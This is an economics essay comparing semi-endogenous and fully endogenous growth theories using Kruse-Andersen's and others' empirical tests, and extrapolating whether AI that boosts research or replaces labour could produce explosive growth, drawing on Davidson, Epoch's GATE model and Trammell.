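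Research policy provides another test, because a permanent increase in research intensity raises growth permanently only if growth is fully endogenous. *R&D policy and Schumpeterian growth theory and evidence* finds that more generous research subsidies raise growth only in the short run, yet concludes that the evidence on research policy as a whole favours fully endogenous growth. The theories are hard to separate with such evidence, because a temporary effect can last for decades in semi-endogenous models.

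Herzer's tests support semi-endogenous growth. He measured research by the number of researchers and used data for the United States from 1981 to 2014 and for 19 other rich countries (500 observations). In both sets, productivity and the number of researchers were cointegrated, while the number of researchers and total employment were not. A 1% increase in researchers went with 0.37% higher productivity in the United States and 0.17% in the other countries. These figures are comparable with Kruse-Andersen's 0.49 because, in the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the workforce. All three imply that productivity grows less than half as fast as the workforce. Herzer also estimates φ at 0.66 for the United States and 0.93 elsewhere, but those values depend on replacing the logarithm of growth with growth itself, so the long-run figures are more reliable.

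This agreement depends on how research is measured. When Herzer replaced the number of researchers with research spending adjusted for general inflation, he found support for neither theory. He suspects that the adjustment is at fault, because researchers' wages and equipment prices do not follow general prices. Kruse-Andersen divides spending by GDP, which avoids an explicit price adjustment, but his model still treats a dollar of research as equivalent to a dollar of ordinary output. If research has become relatively more expensive, a constant share of GDP has bought less of it, and its rising price may explain some of the apparent increase in its difficulty.

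Evidence from individual industries and products avoids some of the problems of short national series. Kruse-Andersen cites work by Bloom and colleagues, first circulated in 2017, which found that research productivity had declined in a range of industries, products and firms, so sustaining exponential growth took more and more research. This fits a φ below one. A defender of second-generation theory can reply that returns could decline on each existing product but stay steady overall if researchers move to new products when old ones run out of improvements. However, the theory in its usual form also assumes steady returns within each product line.

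In *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, Luintel and Pourpourides (2026) asked a related question, whether countries grow faster when they do more research in absolute terms. They found that 26 emerging economies did so between 1988 and 2016, but they found no significant effect in 19 rich countries between 1965 and 2016. They explain the contrast with a semi-endogenous model in which the scale of research affects growth during a country's transition but stops affecting it as the country approaches its long-run path. The result for rich countries counts against first-generation theory, but it cannot distinguish between the two later theories because neither predicts that a larger research effort will permanently raise growth through size alone.

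International data also raise a doubt about any test confined to the United States. Kruse-Andersen chose the United States because other countries' growth since the 1960s may have come largely from catching up, while a country at the frontier must rely on new knowledge. But some of that knowledge comes from abroad. He argues that the constant or the trend would pick up any systematic foreign influence, but he prefers a model without the trend. If foreign research grew faster than American research and its results reached American firms, the research effort behind American productivity grew by more than his data show, and returns to research would have fallen more steeply than he estimates.

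## What the result implies if AI does the work

Kruse-Andersen's estimates imply that the gains from AI run out if it only helps people do research, but that growth accelerates without limit if AI replaces labour throughout the economy. The calculations for both cases extrapolate from his main estimates with MFP and are not his own results.

### AI as a boost to research

Suppose AI doubles what each dollar of research achieves, while employment grows as before. In the long-run relation, this is equivalent to doubling research intensity. With a productivity coefficient of −3.46, MFP eventually ends up 2^(1/3.46) = 1.22 times as high as it would otherwise have been. GDP per worker gains more, because higher productivity also leads firms to install more capital:

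2^(1 / (3.46 × 0.66)) = 1.35

So GDP per worker eventually rises by about 35%. A tenfold rise in research effort would multiply GDP per worker by about 2.7, and a thousandfold rise by about 21. Growth is faster while the economy adjusts, which could take decades or centuries depending on σ. It then returns to the rate that employment growth allows.

Semi-endogenous growth counts against runaway growth because the effectiveness of research would have to rise by about 82% every year to keep GDP per worker growing by 30% a year with constant employment. In second-generation theory, a single doubling of that effectiveness speeds up growth permanently.

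Suppose AI does all the research and costs no more as technology advances, while people still do the other work. The extra output could then fund more research, but not enough to cause runaway growth. When GDP per worker rises by 1%, a constant share of GDP buys 1% more research. But the next 1% rise in GDP per worker takes about 2.3% more research (3.46 × 0.66), so each round of the feedback is less than half as large as the one before. With this feedback, doubling research effort eventually raises GDP per worker by about 72%, rather than 35%.

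### AI as labour

An input is accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable because firms can use some of what they produce to build more machines. Human labour was once accumulable too, because more food supported more people. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this link broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI could do every job and firms could build it as they build other equipment, labour would be accumulable again.

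If AI does the work, output in Kruse-Andersen's model depends on two inputs that firms can build, capital and labour. The exponent on capital is 0.34 and the direct exponent on labour is 0.66. Labour also has an indirect effect, because a larger workforce brings more kinds of capital goods. If the number of kinds is proportional to employment, the estimates imply that this adds 0.34 to labour's exponent (the match with capital's exponent is a coincidence). The three exponents sum to 1.34.

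Doubling both machines and workers then multiplies output by 2^1.34, or about 2.5, even without new technology. If the economy reinvests a constant share of output, the growth rate rises by about 27% each time the inputs double. Without depreciation or new technology, an economy that starts at 10% growth would reach 30% after about 26 years. Output would become infinite after about 39 years, so the model must stop applying before then.

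The other two theories also imply accelerating growth, but without a date at which it becomes infinite.

| Theory | Sum of the exponents on capital and labour | Growth once AI can replace all labour |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous | 1.34 | Rises without limit in finite time |
| Second-generation fully endogenous | 1 | Rises without limit, but is finite at every date |
| Less-than-exponential | 1 | The same, but rises more slowly |

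When the exponents sum to one, machines and AI workers can multiply at a steady rate without better technology. As technology improves, each produces more, so the economy can build new ones faster. In the simplest second-generation models, which count researchers per product, knowledge and the rate at which AI workers multiply both grow exponentially. If technology grew by 1.5% a year, output growth would take more than a century to rise from 10% to 30%. In Kruse-Andersen's version, which measures research by spending, knowledge growth would slowly decline because the cost of research on each product would rise faster than output per product. Output growth would still have no upper limit. The name "less-than-exponential" is misleading here because it describes an economy whose labour force cannot multiply in this way.

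Semi-endogenous theory is more pessimistic than second-generation theory when AI only boosts research, but it implies the fastest acceleration when AI replaces labour. This is because a larger workforce has a lasting benefit in semi-endogenous theory, whereas in second-generation theory new products absorb the extra researchers.

The test is least informative about the benefit of a larger workforce. The choice between the first and last rows of the table therefore depends on the less certain of the two coefficients.

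The figure of 1.34 is also uncertain. If doubling employment raised the number of varieties by only 41% (β = 0.5), the same estimates would give a sum of 1.24. But growth would become infinite in finite time even if variety added nothing to output, as long as β were below one. Research per product would then rise with the number of AI workers, and better technology would make those workers faster to build.

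Several other assumptions matter more. AI must replace people in every task, in both production and research. New AI workers must bring new varieties, as additional human workers did in the American data. The parameters must hold far outside the range that Kruse-Andersen observed. No input can be in fixed supply, though a fixed input such as land would not necessarily prevent the acceleration. If its exponent were 0.1, the sum would fall from 1.34 to 1.24. An essential task that only people can do would be a bigger problem, because output could grow only as fast as people completed that task.

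If AI workers are cheap enough, the choice of theory may hardly matter. Suppose an AI worker and its equipment cost $100,000 to build and produce $60,000 of output a year, half of which pays for more AI workers. With constant returns and no wear and tear, the number of AI workers grows by 30% a year, even without new ideas. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, make this point in general terms.

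### What forecasters take from growth theory

In his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson puts about 75% weight on semi-endogenous models as the explanation of recent growth. According to a footnote in the print version, this is his probability that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income per head. That probability includes models in which people learn by producing things as well as through deliberate research.

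Davidson's main argument is theoretical. In rival models, growth is steady only if a parameter takes one exact value, such as φ = 1. Old discoveries help and hinder research in largely unrelated ways, so he sees no reason for the two effects to cancel out exactly. If they do not, growth either speeds up without limit or falls towards zero. Semi-endogenous models also have an exact condition, that population grows at a constant rate, but this has roughly held over the past century, when population growth was close to exponential.

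This argument would be weaker if some mechanism pushed the economy towards the exact value. Davidson discusses a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms enter at just the rate needed to keep growth steady, but he doubts that it provides such a mechanism. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and Davidson suspects that its assumptions about firms' fixed costs contain another exact condition. Even so, he gives about a 25% chance that income per head in the richest countries will keep growing by around 2% a year until 2100.

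He concludes from semi-endogenous theory that growth of income per head will probably slow as population growth slows if there is no advanced AI, but that explosive growth becomes plausible if AI can replace human workers. He puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. This assumes a chance of more than 30% that such AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does.

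In the historical models Davidson examines, whether growth accelerates depends on whether labour can be accumulated. Changing φ from 0.5 to −2 does not alter whether it accelerates, and he does not argue that diminishing returns to research rule out explosive growth.

Davidson also gives a condition for accelerating growth when AI can replace people in both production and research. The feedback, r/(1 − p), must exceed 1 − φ, where p is the combined exponent on capital and AI labour in production and r is their combined exponent in research. If both are 0.9, which leaves a small role for a fixed input such as land, the feedback is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Davidson's cautious value for φ, taken from the work of Bloom and colleagues, is −2, which makes the threshold 3. The nearest equivalent in Kruse-Andersen's estimates is 3.46, the size of the productivity coefficient, so the condition is met with either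 figure. Under partial automation, with capital's share at about 0.4 in both activities, the feedback is only 0.67, which is below both thresholds. The share would have to rise above 0.75 to meet the condition using Davidson's figure, or 0.78 using 3.46.

Davidson cites Kruse-Andersen's 2017 work for its growth forecast, not for its test. According to an appendix, Kruse-Andersen used a semi-endogenous model to project that GDP per head would grow by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth. In the August thesis, GDP per worker instead grows by 1.1% a year in the long run if employment keeps growing as before, so the 0.45% figure presumably comes from another version or scenario. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's print version cites the same work as an example of models that predict slowing growth.

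Davidson explains in another footnote why he relies little on tests of this kind. He thinks it is very difficult to distinguish the two families of models with data, because nobody knows how long research takes to raise productivity, many other things affect productivity, and researchers must make somewhat arbitrary choices about how to measure research effort. That view is reasonable, given how much the results in this literature conflict. It also means that his 75% is mainly a judgement about which theory is more plausible, and Kruse-Andersen's test is separate evidence for that judgement.

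The research organisation Epoch AI reaches similar conclusions about automation. Potlogea and Ho, writing for Epoch, find that AI labour that can be accumulated causes explosive growth across a range of standard models. They cite a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu on the role of increasing returns, but do not cite Kruse-Andersen. Epoch's own model, GATE, leaves out growth in total factor productivity, so its predictions of explosive growth do not depend on how hard it is to raise productivity across the whole economy. The growth comes from more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which expand the AI workforce.

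In simulations with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors unsure how much automation is possible, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. Growth still exceeded 30% a year around the point of full automation.

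GATE's numbers warrant caution. The default version predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion in commitments they cite for comparison. They conclude that nobody should be confident about whether explosive growth will happen.

### If second-generation theory is right

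In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the economist Phil Trammell worries that researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, rely too heavily on semi-endogenous models in this line of work. His examples include Davidson's assessment of how advanced AI would affect growth, Epoch's model, a 2023 survey by Erdil and colleagues on estimating how research produces technology, and some of his own work. He attributes the preference partly to the chance that Jones, the leading proponent of semi-endogenous growth, is also interested in AI and the long-term future.

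Trammell thinks progress per unit of research has long been declining mostly because ideas are becoming harder to find. But many growth theorists favour second-generation models, and he does not want to dismiss them. When he examined what they imply, he found a flaw that, as far as he could tell, nobody had noticed.

In the earlier example of an economy with 1,000 researchers and 100 products, dropping half the products would give each remaining one 20 researchers instead of 10, so it would improve faster. Second-generation models assume that enough output of the remaining products can make up for the lost variety. Continuing to cut products would therefore raise growth without limit, and almost all these models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. In practice, researchers cannot switch instantly between products, but the models still imply enormous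 gains from making fewer products. Trammell finds this implausible, especially since any country or large company could have tried it.

The flaw also affects the second-generation case in Kruse-Andersen's model, where variety adds nothing to output and fewer products mean more research on each. How much it matters there depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, cutting the number of products to a quarter doubles the growth rate of technology. If σ is 0.042, the value he borrowed, doubling the growth rate would require cutting the number of products by a factor of about 15 million. With returns that low, the flaw has almost no practical importance.

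Trammell sees a similar way to avoid the problem in Young's original model, the only second-generation model he found without it. In that model, extra researchers on the same product soon add very little. Perhaps no team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If so, full automation would still make the growth rate rise without limit, because AI workers could build more AI workers at an ever faster rate. But the growth rate would rise at most exponentially, which could be fairly slow. This agrees with the second row of the table above.

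The alternative is that the models are right and the economy has wasted enormous effort on new varieties, because each entrepreneur needs their own product to make a profit. AI researchers could then bring extremely fast growth by coordinating on a narrower range of products, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than human researchers generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible. Either way, rejecting semi-endogenous theory would mainly widen the range of possible growth rates under full automation, without making accelerating growth unlikely.

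### When partial automation is enough

The calculations for research alone and for full replacement of labour assume a single kind of technology. But research on AI may have much better returns than research in general, and its results can make other research cheaper. Davidson has a simple model in which one kind of technology determines how efficiently firms can build AI systems. If φ is above zero for that technology, growth becomes explosive whatever the value of φ elsewhere. An average for the whole American economy, like Kruse-Andersen's, therefore cannot rule out explosive growth that starts in one sector.

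*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in a semi-endogenous model with several research sectors. Automation can offset diminishing returns because progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

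*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by the same researchers in World Commerce Review, gives a threshold of 13% of tasks automated. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. These figures are far lower than those in Davidson's earlier condition, but they depend on the model's strong assumption that abundant AI work can compensate for the slower growth of work that only people can do.

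If AI labour cannot make up for the tasks that still need humans, extra AI workers add less and less as their numbers grow, and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The outcome then depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated relative to the growth of AI labour, and the American data that Kruse-Andersen used contain little information about that.
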